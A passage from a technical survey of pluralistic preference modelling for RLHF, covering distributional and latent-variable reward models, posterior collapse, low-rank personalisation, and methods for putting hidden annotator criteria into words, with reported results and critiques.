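where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. The loss is again minus the logarithm of the probability of the observed choice. This is Thurstone's model with a separate spread for each specimen.

Suppose A's mean is 1 higher than B's. If both spreads are 0.5, the model predicts that 92 per cent of choices will favour A. If one spread is 2 instead, it predicts 69 per cent. When annotators split 69 to 31, the average loss is 0.84 with the narrow spreads and 0.62 with the wide one, so training to reduce the loss favours the wider spread.

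The network could fit the same 69 per cent split between A and B by keeping both spreads at 0.5 and shrinking the gap between the means to 0.34. Comparisons with a third response can show which explanation is right. Suppose opinions of B vary widely (mean 0, spread 2), while A has a mean of 1 and C a mean of −1, both with spreads of 0.5. Then A beats B 69 per cent of the time, B beats C 69 per cent, and A beats C 99.8 per cent. A Bradley–Terry model that fitted the first two figures would predict only 83 per cent for the third. In many datasets each prompt has only two responses, so the network has to learn the spread from similar responses to other prompts.

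In the other, categorical version, the network assigns probabilities to a fixed set of evenly spaced rewards, so it can represent two groups with opposing preferences as two separate peaks.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested both versions on HH-RLHF's mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They measured the share of variation in reward that the responses themselves explain:

$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\mu)}{\mathrm{Var}(\mu) + \text{average of } \sigma^2}.$$

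| Training data | $r^2$, normal version | $r^2$, categorical version |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness comparisons | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

In both versions, explained variance was lowest on the mixed data, although the network received no indication that annotators had followed two sets of instructions. A single value means little, however, because the normal version gave 0.53 for the mixture and the categorical version gave the same value for harmlessness comparisons alone. A developer would need a comparable dataset with one known instruction to tell whether a value is low.

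A developer can also use the spread to score responses cautiously, ranking them by a reward near the bottom of each distribution instead of by the mean. Siththaranjan and colleagues used the first percentile, which for a normal distribution is $\mu - 2.33\sigma$. A harmful answer with a mean of 1 and a spread of 2 would score −3.7. A refusal with a mean of 0 and a spread of 0.5 would score −1.2 and rank higher.

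On the jailbreak prompts, models with standard training scored the harmful answer higher 25 per cent of the time. Cautious scoring cut this to 13 per cent with the categorical version and 20 per cent with the normal one, but accuracy on the helpfulness comparisons fell from 68 to 66 per cent in both cases. Without caution, the new models scored the harmful answer higher 32 and 31 per cent of the time. The benefit therefore came from penalising disagreement, since their mean scores were no better than ordinary scores.

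Penalising disagreement makes sense when the disagreement is about danger. In the college example, however, most people would rather not read about the Pell Grant, and the first percentile falls among them, so cautious scoring would leave out the grant even with a perfect estimate of the distribution.

The loss also treats the rewards of the two responses as independent, although the same person judges both. Suppose half of the annotators love long answers and half hate them, but they all prefer the same one of two long answers. A model that gives both answers wide reward spreads predicts a nearly even split in their choices. To fit the actual choices, training has to narrow the spreads, which hides the disagreement about length. Comparisons also don't determine the common scale of the means and spreads, though anchor ratings can set it.

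### A latent variable for each user

A wide spread shows that people disagree about a response, but not what a particular user would think of it. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) infer a user's opinion from a few of that user's own choices.

The model has two parts, an encoder and a reward model. The encoder takes a few comparisons made by one user. A pretrained language model turns each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, and the encoder combines these embeddings with the user's choices. It outputs a mean and a spread for each entry of $z$, a short list of numbers that represents the user's taste. The reward model then takes a new response and a $z$ drawn from this distribution, and outputs a reward $r(x,y,z)$. The model adapts to a new user from their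 answers to between two and eight survey questions, without further training.

Training maximises an expression called the evidence lower bound:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid D)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w,z) - r(x,y_l,z)\big)\big] - \gamma\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid D)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

Here $D$ is the set of comparisons the encoder reads, $q$ is the distribution it outputs, and $p$ is the prior, a standard normal distribution that is the same for everyone.

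The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry log-probability, averaged over the encoder's distribution of $z$ for this user. It rises when $z$ helps to predict what the user chooses. The second term, weighted by $\gamma$, penalises the encoder for moving away from the prior, and so for storing information about the user. This discourages it from memorising individual answers and keeps the values of $z$ in a region that the reward model was trained on.

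The name comes from what the expression approximates. Ideally, training would maximise the log-probability of each choice after averaging over every possible $z$, but that average requires too much computation. With $\gamma = 1$, the expression above never exceeds this log-probability, so raising the expression raises a lower bound on it.

Suppose half of the users pick the longer response 90 per cent of the time and the other half pick the shorter one 90 per cent of the time. A model that does not use $z$ predicts an even split, with an average loss of 0.69. A model given the user's type has an average loss of 0.33, a reduction of 0.37 per choice. If the encoder represents the two types as distributions with means of +1 and −1, each with a spread of 0.5, the KL divergence is 0.82. With $\gamma = 1$, this penalty is larger than the reduction in loss on one choice, so the total loss is lower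 if the encoder leaves out the user's type. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the penalty falls to 0.08, and encoding the type lowers the total loss.

### When the model ignores the user

In *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kim and Kim (2026) found that the user variable often ends up carrying no information, a failure known as posterior collapse. They simulated users by choosing the winner of each comparison according to GPT-4's scores for one criterion, such as helpfulness or honesty. With four types of user, the variable collapsed at every setting they tried.

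The penalty for storing information can't be the main cause. Kim and Kim used values of $\gamma$ from 0.0000003 to 0.00003, which would shrink the penalty of 0.82 in the example above to almost nothing. They point instead to the difficulty of the task. Comparisons of long, varied texts give the encoder a noisy signal, while the reward model can already predict many choices from the prompt and the responses. The reward model learns to ignore $z$, and then even a tiny penalty is enough to push the encoder's output back to the prior.

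A developer can check for collapse by counting the entries of $z$ whose mean varies noticeably between users. Another check is to swap the chosen and rejected responses in all of a user's comparisons, which creates an imaginary user with the opposite taste. The swap roughly reverses the sign of the mean of $z$ in a working model but leaves it unchanged in a collapsed one. The spread stays the same in both.

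Kim and Kim used this pattern to design a remedy, swap-guided preference learning. Its loss includes a penalty that pushes apart the means for a user and the imaginary opposite and keeps their spreads similar. The method also gives $z$ a more flexible distribution and adjusts how strongly $z$ affects the reward. The table shows how accurately a 3-billion-parameter model predicts choices. In the pets test, two types of user read descriptions of four animals and disagree only about dogs and cats.

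| Method | Pets | Two types of user | Four types of user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 57.5% | 62.3% | 57.1% |
| Variational preference learning | 99.7% | 62.4% | 57.0% |
| Swap-guided preference learning | 100.0% | 63.3% | 61.6% |

With two types of user, variational preference learning did not collapse at the setting in the table, where 88 per cent of the entries of $z$ varied between users. Its accuracy was still no better than a Bradley–Terry model's, so $z$ can vary between users without helping to predict what they want. The swap-guided method's new penalty directly encourages $z$ to vary, so accuracy is better evidence for the method than the number of active entries.

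Poddar and colleagues had reported much larger gains on similar simulated users. With GPT-2 as the base model, accuracy rose from 50 to 75 per cent for two types of user and from 53 to 61 per cent for four. They had removed comparisons on which all the types agreed, which left an ordinary reward model with little to learn. Their method still beat the alternatives when they reversed a quarter of a user's survey answers to simulate mistakes. When they reversed half, the answers carried no information, and the method did about as well as an ordinary reward model.

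Rewards might range from 0 to 1 for one value of $z$ and from 0 to 100 for another, so a few users could dominate the training of a policy on these rewards. Poddar and colleagues therefore replaced each reward with its average chance of beating the alternatives for that user, a personal Borda count. In simulated robot tasks, a single policy that takes $z$ as input could then serve users with different goals. Choosing the most informative survey questions halved the number needed.

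### Shared dimensions with personal weights

A developer can also describe everyone's tastes with the same few dimensions, weighted differently for each person, instead of learning an encoder. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) borrows this approach from recommender systems. Most cells in a table of users' film ratings are empty, but a few shared dimensions can often predict the missing ratings. There are too many possible responses to list in a table, so a network computes each response's values on the dimensions.

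If $R_1, \dots, R_K$ are the shared dimensions, the reward for user $u$ is

$$r_u(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\,R_k(x,y).$$

Training fits the dimensions and all users' weights together, using the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss with each user's own reward. In LoRe, a user's weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. For a new user, the developer keeps the dimensions fixed and fits only the weights. This takes far less data than training a separate reward model, because there may be only five or ten weights, while a linear scoring head for one person can have 4,096 parameters.

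Suppose the dimensions are detail and warmth. Response A scores 2 for detail and 0 for warmth, and response B scores 0 for detail and 1 for warmth. A user who gives each dimension a weight of 0.5 has a reward gap of 0.5 in favour of A and picks A 62 per cent of the time. A user with weights of 0.2 for detail and 0.8 for warmth has a gap of 0.4 in favour of B and picks A 40 per cent of the time.

*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a network to place each response in a space and gives each user an ideal point there. The reward falls with the squared distance between the response and that point. Each user's ideal point is a blend of a few prototypes that the model learns from all users. This suits tastes that peak in the middle. If short, medium and long summaries lie at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, a user whose ideal point is 1 likes medium best, whereas a weight on length alone would always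 favour the shortest or the longest. In a second version of PAL, each prototype is a direction that depends on the prompt. Bose and colleagues point out that this version is a special case of their own model.

Chen and colleagues tested PAL on summaries of Reddit posts, where most users preferred longer summaries and a minority preferred shorter ones. PAL correctly predicted 93 per cent of choices by users in the training data. For new users, it reached 92 per cent after ten comparisons each, while a rival method that had done nearly as well on known users reached only 55 per cent. The dataset defined users by the length they preferred, so the test shows that PAL can find one strong taste that splits people into two groups, but real tastes rarely divide people so clearly.

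### Principal components

*Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extracts dimensions of preference without knowing who made each choice. For each of 550,000 comparisons, the method subtracts the embedding of the rejected response from that of the chosen one. Principal component analysis then finds the direction along which these differences vary most, then the direction of most variation at right angles to those already found, and so on. Each direction serves as a scoring head. Heads that better predict a new user's choices in a few comparisons get more weight for that user.

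These components mostly describe how responses differ rather than what people prefer. Reversing an annotator's choice flips the sign of the difference between the embeddings, but variation along a line is the same in both directions. The choices affect the components only through the average difference, which the analysis subtracts first.

Luo and colleagues support the method with an approximate derivation that links principal components to preference learning. They leave one constant in it unspecified, but its value is −1/4. Because a covariance matrix has no negative eigenvalues, the only solution to their equation is then a reward of zero for every response. The derivation therefore doesn't support even the approximate link they claim.

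The method still found useful heads. The best of the first 100 for humour ranked 96 per cent of test pairs correctly, compared with 69 per cent for an ordinary reward model on the same base. The figures for user-friendliness were 80 and 51 per cent. Luo and colleagues picked the best head for each attribute by its score on the test itself, which inflates the result. If 100 heads guessed at random on 80 pairs, the best would score about 64 per cent, so chance alone does not explain the 96 per cent. But pairs in a humour test tend to differ in similar ways, so one of the many directions in the embedding is likely to rank them correctly whether or not humour affected the annotators' choices.

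### When the dimensions are identifiable

Even unlimited preference data do not determine the individual dimensions of a weighted sum. Suppose a user's reward is 0.7 times detail plus 0.3 times warmth. The same reward equals 0.5 times "detail plus warmth" plus 0.2 times "detail minus warmth". Any other user's weights can be converted in the same way, so the choices can identify each user's reward and the set of rewards that the dimensions can produce together, but not which dimensions are the real ones.

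LoRe requires each user's weights to be non-negative and add up to 1, which rules out some of these alternatives but not all. Suppose every user puts between 30 and 70 per cent of the weight on detail and the rest on warmth. Two blended factors, one with 70 per cent detail and 30 per cent warmth and the other with the reverse, would fit everyone just as well as pure detail and pure warmth.

How much a developer can infer from the data also depends on how much users' tastes vary. If everyone weights detail and humour equally, their choices depend only on the sum of the two, so a response with 3 for detail and 1 for humour looks the same as one with 1 for detail and 3 for humour. However much data these users provide, the developer can't learn from it which response to give a new user who cares only about humour. The developer can separate the two factors if some users care more about detail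 and others more about humour.

*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) gives the general condition that users' weights must span every direction of reward that could change which response is best for someone. It assumes a finite set of users, each with a best response that beats the next best by at least a fixed margin. If the condition holds, the total loss from poor recommendations stays bounded for a simple learner that repeatedly fits the data and acts on the result, however long it runs. If the condition fails, the loss for a broad class of learners keeps growing, at least in proportion to the logarithm of time. The theorem concerns recommendations, so it doesn't settle whether the hidden factors are "detail and warmth" or their sum and difference.

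### Do real users have different weights?

Most of these results come from simulated users whose tastes differ by design. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) looked for such differences in real people's choices. They split each user's weights into a shared part and a personal deviation, and allowed negative weights so that two users can have opposite preferences on the same dimension. Setting all the deviations to zero then shows how much the personal part contributes.

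They used 1,029 participants from PRISM and 200 from Community Alignment, a dataset collected in five countries. The Community Alignment users had supplied a median of 225 comparisons. On Community Alignment, their method predicted 67 per cent of held-out choices, compared with 64 per cent for the pretrained reward model they started from. Removing the personal deviations changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so the gain came from the shared part, which had adapted the reward model to this population as a whole.

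More data per person did not help, even for the 37 users with at least 250 comparisons. Fitting weights for new users from five comparisons each lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, because the weights picked up noise. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticises earlier methods for estimating each user's weights separately and as single values, with no measure of uncertainty. That criticism fits the result, since a method that accounted for the uncertainty left by five comparisons could keep a new user's weights close to the shared ones.

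A method may fail to detect differences in taste because it is too weak, so Eldagla and colleagues also tested theirs on differences they had created. They made 60 artificial users whose tastes conflicted. A single direction for everyone predicted only 52 per cent of these users' choices, while a direction fitted to each user predicted 91 per cent. They then added an artificial preference to the real PRISM responses, giving two groups of users opposite tastes, and accuracy rose from 54 to 83 per cent. The data would therefore have been enough to detect a taste of that strength.

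The result rules out strong, constant tastes of the kind these models look for. People might still have weaker tastes, or ones that depend on the topic, such as wanting short answers about cooking and long ones about politics. The embeddings came from a reward model trained to give every response one score, which may have discarded features that people disagree about. Much of the disagreement in these datasets may also be wavering, which no personal weight could predict. Kang describes the wider evidence on personalisation as mixed, with some studies reporting gains and another finding that ordinary models often do as well or better.

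### Criteria that depend on the prompt

The relevant criteria also change with the task. A mathematical proof should be correct and rigorous, while a story needs variety. A question about killing a computer process calls for less concern about safety than one about killing a person, though the wording may be almost the same. In *Latent Preference Coding*, Gong, Guan and colleagues (2025) try to learn such differences without a predefined list of criteria.

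Their model has a codebook, a set of learned vectors that each stand for a possible factor behind people's choices. A network called the prior reads the prompt and predicts how much weight each code should get. During training, a second network, the posterior, also sees which response the annotator chose. The policy reads the resulting blend of codes, $z$, along with the prompt. The training objective adapts DPO:

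$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho_z(y_w) - \beta \log \rho_z(y_l)\big)\big] - \gamma\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x, y_w \succ y_l)\,\|\,p(z \mid x)\big),$$

where $\rho_z$ is the probability ratio from DPO when both the policy and the reference model also read $z$.

The first term rewards codes that make the annotator's choice easier to explain. On its own, it would let the posterior store which response won in the codes. The second term prevents this by keeping the posterior close to the prior, which depends only on the prompt. After training, the developer discards the posterior and uses the prior to pick the codes for each new prompt.

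Gong and colleagues report consistent improvements across three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three training methods, including DPO. The codes also differed between data sources, and training became more robust to incorrect labels. However, the model has no information about the user, so two people who enter the same prompt get the same distribution over codes. Gong and colleagues leave differences between people to future work.

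*VRM* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Variational Reward Modeling, which adds similar variables to a reward model. One latent variable is a set of weights on stated objectives such as helpfulness and honesty, which the model infers from the prompt. The other represents features of the response, such as coherence, which the model infers from the prompt and response. The reward depends on both variables. The loss combines the Bradley–Terry term, a KL penalty for each variable, and a term that trains the weights on the dataset's scores for each objective.

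This last term is a questionable guide to which objectives mattered in the choice. It standardises the chosen response's scores and converts them into weights that add up to 1, so an objective gets more weight when the chosen response scored well on it. Suppose the chosen response scores 1 for honesty and 0 for helpfulness, and the rejected one scores 1 for honesty and −1 for helpfulness. The two are equally honest, so only helpfulness can explain the choice, but the method's target gives honesty 73 per cent of the weight.

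Liu, Xu and colleagues report that their method aligns better with human preferences than existing methods do. But their training data, UltraFeedback, contains GPT-4's judgements, so the weights describe GPT-4's criteria at best. They also prove an upper bound on the model's error, which they present as a theoretical advantage. The bound includes a penalty of about the square root of half the average KL divergence per comparison. If that divergence reaches 2, the bound guarantees only that the error is below roughly 100 per cent. The penalty is smallest when the latent variables depend on neither the prompt nor the response, which is the failure that Kim and Kim found.

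### Better predictions or recovered criteria?

A model can predict choices well for reasons unrelated to anyone's criteria. LoRe's published results are an extreme case. Eldagla and colleagues found that its code had formatted chosen responses as ordinary text and rejected ones as programming lists, with brackets and quotation marks. A model could identify the chosen response by detecting the brackets, and every learned dimension converged on the direction that detected them. After the researchers fixed the formatting, accuracy on held-out comparisons fell from about 98 to 59 per cent, no better than the reward model LoRe had started from. They report that LoRe's creators confirmed the bug had affected the published figures.

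The gap remains even when the data are clean. On the artificial users, Eldagla and colleagues' method predicted about 89 per cent of choices even with a single shared dimension. In a related test with the same kind of users, the inferred taste was closest to the user's own true taste for only about half of them. Many different descriptions of a person can predict the same choices, especially when the test resembles the training data.

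The gains from Latent Preference Coding and Variational Reward Modeling are therefore evidence of better models, but only weak evidence that the latent variables match what people considered. Codes might differ between data sources because people applied different criteria, but the sources also contain different prompts, so the codes could instead reflect the subject. A more direct test would change one feature of a response, such as its tone, and check whether people's choices shift as the inferred weights predict. This could show that a dimension affects choices even before anyone has named it.

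For many uses, a developer doesn't need to know people's true criteria. A music service can recommend songs without knowing why people like them. The true criteria matter when a policy optimises the inferred reward and starts producing responses unlike those in the data, because two sets of criteria that predict the same past choices may rank the new responses differently.

### Synthetic data in latent space

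"Latent" also has an unrelated use in reward modelling, where it refers to a network's internal representation of text. Tao, Du and Li (2025), in *Limited Preference Data?*, generate extra training data from such representations. They compress the embeddings of chosen and rejected responses into short codes, add a little random noise, and convert the results back into embeddings. Each new embedding keeps the original's "chosen" or "rejected" label. They then train a small reward model on both the real and synthetic pairs.

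Starting from 1,000 comparisons, the method beat approaches that write and label new text, and it generated data 18 times faster. Tao and colleagues prove that a synthetic pair keeps the original order of preference as long as the original gap in reward outweighs the noise and compression errors. But the latent codes represent responses, not an annotator's taste or reasons. If the original annotators favoured long answers because they were in a hurry, the synthetic pairs will favour long answers too.

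## Can the hidden criteria be put into words?

The latent variables in the previous section are lists of numbers. If a model infers that a user puts a weight of 0.7 on the third dimension, the user can't tell whether that is right, and the developer can't tell whether it reflects a preference the model should follow or a bias it should correct. Researchers have therefore tried several methods of turning choice data, or a model trained on it, into criteria that people can read and dispute.

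### Naming the differences between responses

In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) represent the difference between the two responses in each comparison by subtracting one response's embedding from the other's. This gives a list of 1,536 numbers with no obvious meaning. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns a dictionary and rebuilds each list from a few of its entries. The dictionary has only 32 entries, called features, and a typical pair uses four. This restriction encourages each feature to stand for one recognisable difference, such as emojis in one response and none in the other. The sign of a feature's value shows which response has more of the quality.

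GPT-5 reads five pairs with high values on a feature and writes a short description of what separates the responses. A smaller model then applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the description if the model's answers correlate significantly with the feature's values. On average, 19.6 of the 32 features passed this test. With principal components, which Luo and colleagues used, only 4.9 of 32 passed.

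With 300 pairs and a correction for testing 32 features, a description needs a correlation of only about 0.18 to pass. The average over all the features was 0.33. The smaller model can only answer "first", "second" or "neither", so even a perfect description would score below 1. Still, many descriptions must leave out much of what the feature responds to, and Movva and colleagues advise developers to read examples before relying on a description.

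The last step brings in the annotators' choices, through a logistic regression for each feature:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma \ell).$$

Here $z_j$ is the pair's value on feature $j$ and $\ell$ is the difference in word count. The coefficient $\beta_j$ measures how strongly the feature predicts choices between responses of equal length.

The earlier steps are useful even before annotators choose between responses, because annotators can't express a preference about something that never varies. The annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 models and differ mostly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment's responses came from one model that the developers had prompted for four answers with diverse values. They differ more in content, such as whether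 they discuss social justice. A developer could check how the responses differ before paying anyone to choose between them.

### How much of the signal the features keep

Movva and colleagues measure prediction by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher prediction to a random pair that response A won than to one that A lost. Guessing gives 0.5. Across five datasets, the features averaged 0.672 and a reward model fine-tuned on the same data averaged 0.766. The features' advantage over guessing was 84 per cent of the embeddings' and 67 per cent of the reward model's.

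The second figure varies widely between datasets. The features kept 93 per cent of the reward model's advantage on data from Arena, but only 30 per cent on HH-RLHF, so the descriptions miss most of what the reward model learned from HH-RLHF. This may be partly because the features describe responses without the prompt. Letting the embeddings of prompt and response interact raised AUC on HH-RLHF from 0.647 to 0.674. The researchers removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics questions, because embeddings are unlikely to represent correctness. The percentages therefore apply to subjective conversations and would probably be lower elsewhere.

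### What the datasets reward

The table lists some of the criteria Movva and colleagues found. The last column shows the change in predicted win rate, in percentage points, when a response has the feature.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Gives direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question | +7 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
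| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| PRISM | Keeps a neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Community Alignment | Offers practical steps instead of advice about mindset | +17 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
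| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

Some preferences reverse between datasets. Flippant jokes make a response more likely to be preferred on Reddit and Arena but less likely in HH-RLHF. Developers often train reward models on mixtures of such datasets. If a model's input doesn't identify the source of each comparison, the model will average the conflicting preferences, as happened with HH-RLHF's helpfulness and harmlessness instructions.

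A developer would probably not want some of the other criteria. HH-RLHF's annotators disliked uncertainty, perhaps because an evasive answer is unhelpful, but a model could learn to sound sure of everything. The strongest criterion in Arena was a dislike of refusals. In the pairs with the highest values on this feature, one response typically refused a toxic request and the other complied, and voters overwhelmingly chose the one that complied.

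Movva and colleagues tested the effect of correcting these votes. They reversed the labels of up to 1,000 comparisons with the highest values on the refusal feature, then trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on the result. Its accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9 to 46.2 per cent, where guessing would give 25, and its other abilities did not measurably change. Reversing the same votes also changed the scores of 16 of 30 models by at least 50 points on a leaderboard computed from the votes.

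An accuracy of 46 per cent is still poor for a safety test, but the experiment shows that a fairly small, identifiable set of comparisons caused much of the damage. The corrected reward model no longer describes what Arena's voters preferred, because the researchers overruled them. Most people would agree with that decision, but the researchers based it on their own view of safety, because the method can't determine from the data whether voters should be overruled.

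Readable features also let a developer choose what to personalise. In Community Alignment, most annotators preferred lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18 per cent preferred paragraphs, and people differed more on this feature than on any other. Fitting a personal weight for this feature alone, using 16 conversations per person, raised AUC by about one percentage point. Eldagla and colleagues had found almost no benefit on the same dataset from fitting personal weights for many dimensions at once. A single large difference may be easier to estimate. The gain is small, but the developer can adapt formatting to each user without adapting to their politics.

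### Principles that reproduce the labels

Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, run Constitutional AI backwards. Instead of giving an AI judge principles that people wrote, they look for a short list of principles, a constitution $c$, that would lead the judge to make the choices already in the dataset:

$$\arg\max_c\; \text{agreement}\big(p_{\text{original}},\, p_{\text{judge}}(c)\big) \quad \text{with at most } n \text{ principles}.$$

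A language model reads one comparison at a time and proposes principles that might explain it, such as "select the more polite output". An algorithm groups similar proposals and keeps one from each group. The language model then applies each remaining principle to every comparison, voting for one response or marking the principle irrelevant. The method drops principles that apply to fewer than a tenth of the comparisons, ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect ones, and keeps the top few.

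The results on real human choices are hard to interpret because the AI judge already agrees with people before it reads a constitution, or list of written principles. On AlpacaEval, a set of 648 comparisons that four annotators each judged, GPT-4o did about equally well with and without a constitution. The researchers therefore reversed all the labels, making the response people had rejected the right answer. GPT-4o alone agreed with 27 per cent of the reversed labels in the test set. With a constitution written from 65 other comparisons, it agreed with 66 per cent. GPT-3.5 never did better than chance on the reversed labels, even with the same constitutions. A few sentences can evidently convey preferences to a judge that can follow them, but for ordinary annotators, the test has almost no power to show whether the sentences describe their preferences.

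A constitution based on only a few of a person's choices can fit them by luck. Findeis and colleagues wrote one for each of two Arena users, from 9 and 12 choices, and had too little data to hold any back for testing. If a language model proposed 100 principles unrelated to a user's taste, about two would match at least eight of nine choices by chance. The researchers warn that several constitutions may explain the same data equally well, and that someone could pick whichever explanation of a demographic group's choices suits their own prejudices.

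The wording of a principle can also add a judgement that the choices don't contain. On larger datasets, Findeis and colleagues tested the principle of selecting the response that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity". It applied to 97 per cent of Arena's comparisons and matched the voters' choice in 57 per cent of those. The same votes would support "select the more thorough response" about as well. They show that longer responses won slightly more often, but the language model added the judgement that those responses were too long.

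Movva and colleagues compared their autoencoder method with Inverse Constitutional AI, which uses prompting, by taking the top ten criteria from each on five datasets. Of the 50 criteria from each method, 43 from the autoencoder and 28 from Inverse Constitutional AI significantly predicted choices. Inverse Constitutional AI also missed the preference for unsafe answers in the Arena data. When they put both sets of criteria into one regression, 34 from the autoencoder and 21 from Inverse Constitutional AI remained significant. The autoencoder tends to find specific patterns and the prompting method broad ones, so a developer could reasonably use both.

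### Starting from the reasons people might give

In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz and colleagues ask a language model what people might care about in a given kind of choice, before they look at anyone's choices.

The researchers sample 100 pairs of options, such as films, and ask the model for five reasons to choose each option. The model merges the resulting 1,000 or so reasons into roughly 50 themes, and then into 10 or 15 named dimensions, each with a description of its low and high ends. For films, the dimensions include emotional depth, humour and suspense. The model then compares options on one dimension at a time, and a Bradley–Terry fit converts these comparisons into a score for each option. For each dimension, a regression finds the direction in the embedding space that best predicts the scores. A person's choices can then be fitted with ten weights instead of 4,096.

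The names also let people correct the model. Suppose someone chooses a film that is both funnier and more violent than the alternative. The system might then show them the statements "You love humor" and "You like action intensity", and the person can remove the second. If $u_t$ is the chosen option's values minus the rejected option's on trial $t$, the weights $\theta$ minimise

$$\sum_t -\log \sigma(\theta \cdot u_t) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2 + \frac{\mu}{2}\|\theta - \bar\theta\|^2.$$

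The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, and the second keeps the weights small. The third pulls the weights towards $\bar\theta$, the weights implied by the edited statements, and $\mu$ sets how strongly the edits count relative to the choices.

Wojtowicz and colleagues ran two experiments with preregistered hypotheses. In one, 450 people judged which of two actions in a moral dilemma was more ethical or understandable. In the other, 449 people chose films to watch. Everyone made 20 choices. One group only made choices, a second could also affirm or remove the system's statements, and a third could change each statement on a five-level scale, for instance from "love" to "indifferent".

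The table shows the gain in accuracy on held-out choices, in percentage points. The live settings are those the system used during the experiment. The researchers chose the tuned settings afterward, using data from other participants.

| Comparison | Dilemmas, tuned | Dilemmas, live | Films, tuned | Films, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named dimensions, against random ones | +8.1 | +7.3 | +6.8 | +4.6 |
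| Affirming or removing statements, against no edits | +4.5 | +1.8 | −0.7 | +0.1 |
| Changing statements on a scale, against no edits | +2.3 | +1.1 | +2.6 | +0.5 |

The gain from named dimensions over random directions is solid, but random directions are a weak baseline. Ten of them, out of 4,096, capture on average about 0.2 per cent of the variation between options, while the named dimensions capture about 15 per cent. The top ten principal components are a more informative comparison. They capture more variation than the named dimensions (26 per cent for dilemmas and 31 per cent for films), yet their predictions were no better for films and slightly worse for dilemmas. The named dimensions therefore do seem to capture differences that matter to people. The gain from editing is less certain, because only one of the four gains was statistically significant with the live settings. A developer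 would need a pilot study to choose good settings for a new domain.

Neither experiment used responses from a language model, but the researchers built 15 dimensions for them, including conciseness, structure and emotional resonance. These captured only 6 per cent of the variation between responses, compared with 14 to 17 per cent for dilemmas, films and wines. The best possible 15 directions would have captured about 43 per cent. The figures are rough because the sample contained just 50 responses.

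This "coverage" measures how much of the variation in embeddings the dimensions capture, rather than how well they explain people's choices. Changing Jacob Zuma's name to Cyril Ramaphosa's may barely change a response's embedding, but it determines whether the answer is right. A low figure means that the dimensions omit most of the ways in which the responses differ. Nobody has tested whether those differences matter, so the figure doesn't show that the dimensions miss 94 per cent of what people care about.

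The method also favours some kinds of explanation over others. It prompts a language model for tastes that would apply to many options, and the model is unlikely to answer that someone picked the longer text because they were tired. This is an advantage for inferring goals, since it supplies one of the normative assumptions that behaviour can't. But it makes the method a poor tool for auditing a dataset, because a developer doing an audit wants to find the choices that annotators made because they were tired.

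### Probing a model's internals

A developer can also look for criteria inside a language model or reward model instead of in the choices. *SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses existing sparse autoencoders trained on the internal representations of Gemma and Llama models. The method counts how often each of an autoencoder's directions is active in chosen and in rejected responses, then keeps the 128 directions most skewed towards chosen responses and the 128 most skewed towards rejected ones. A small network turns a response's position along these 256 directions into a score. With about 1,000 comparisons for each task, SparseRM matched or beat most of the rival reward models. It trains about 0.13 million parameters, compared with 39 to 108 million for each rival.

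The researchers call these directions interpretable, but they don't put any of them into words. Their own controls also suggest that the particular directions matter little:

| Input to the small network | SafeRLHF | Red-teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected directions | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| Random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| The full representation | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |

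If random directions predict almost as well, the information is spread widely through the representation, and accurate predictions are not evidence that the selected directions are the criteria. Selecting them may still help in other ways. When the researchers used the scores to filter training data for a policy, the selected directions gave slightly better results than the full representation. But SparseRM is better described as a reward model that needs little compute than as an explanation of how a reward model works.

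Christian and colleagues (2025) used a much simpler probe that needs no autoencoder. They had reward models score one-word answers to the question of what the greatest thing ever is, then looked for the highest-scoring words. This measures the reward model's output directly, without a second model to interpret features. Movva and colleagues object that it is unclear how the results extend to the prompts people write. The probe also can't show which comparisons in the training data produced a strange score, which a developer needs to know to correct them.

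### Explicit rewards from demonstrations

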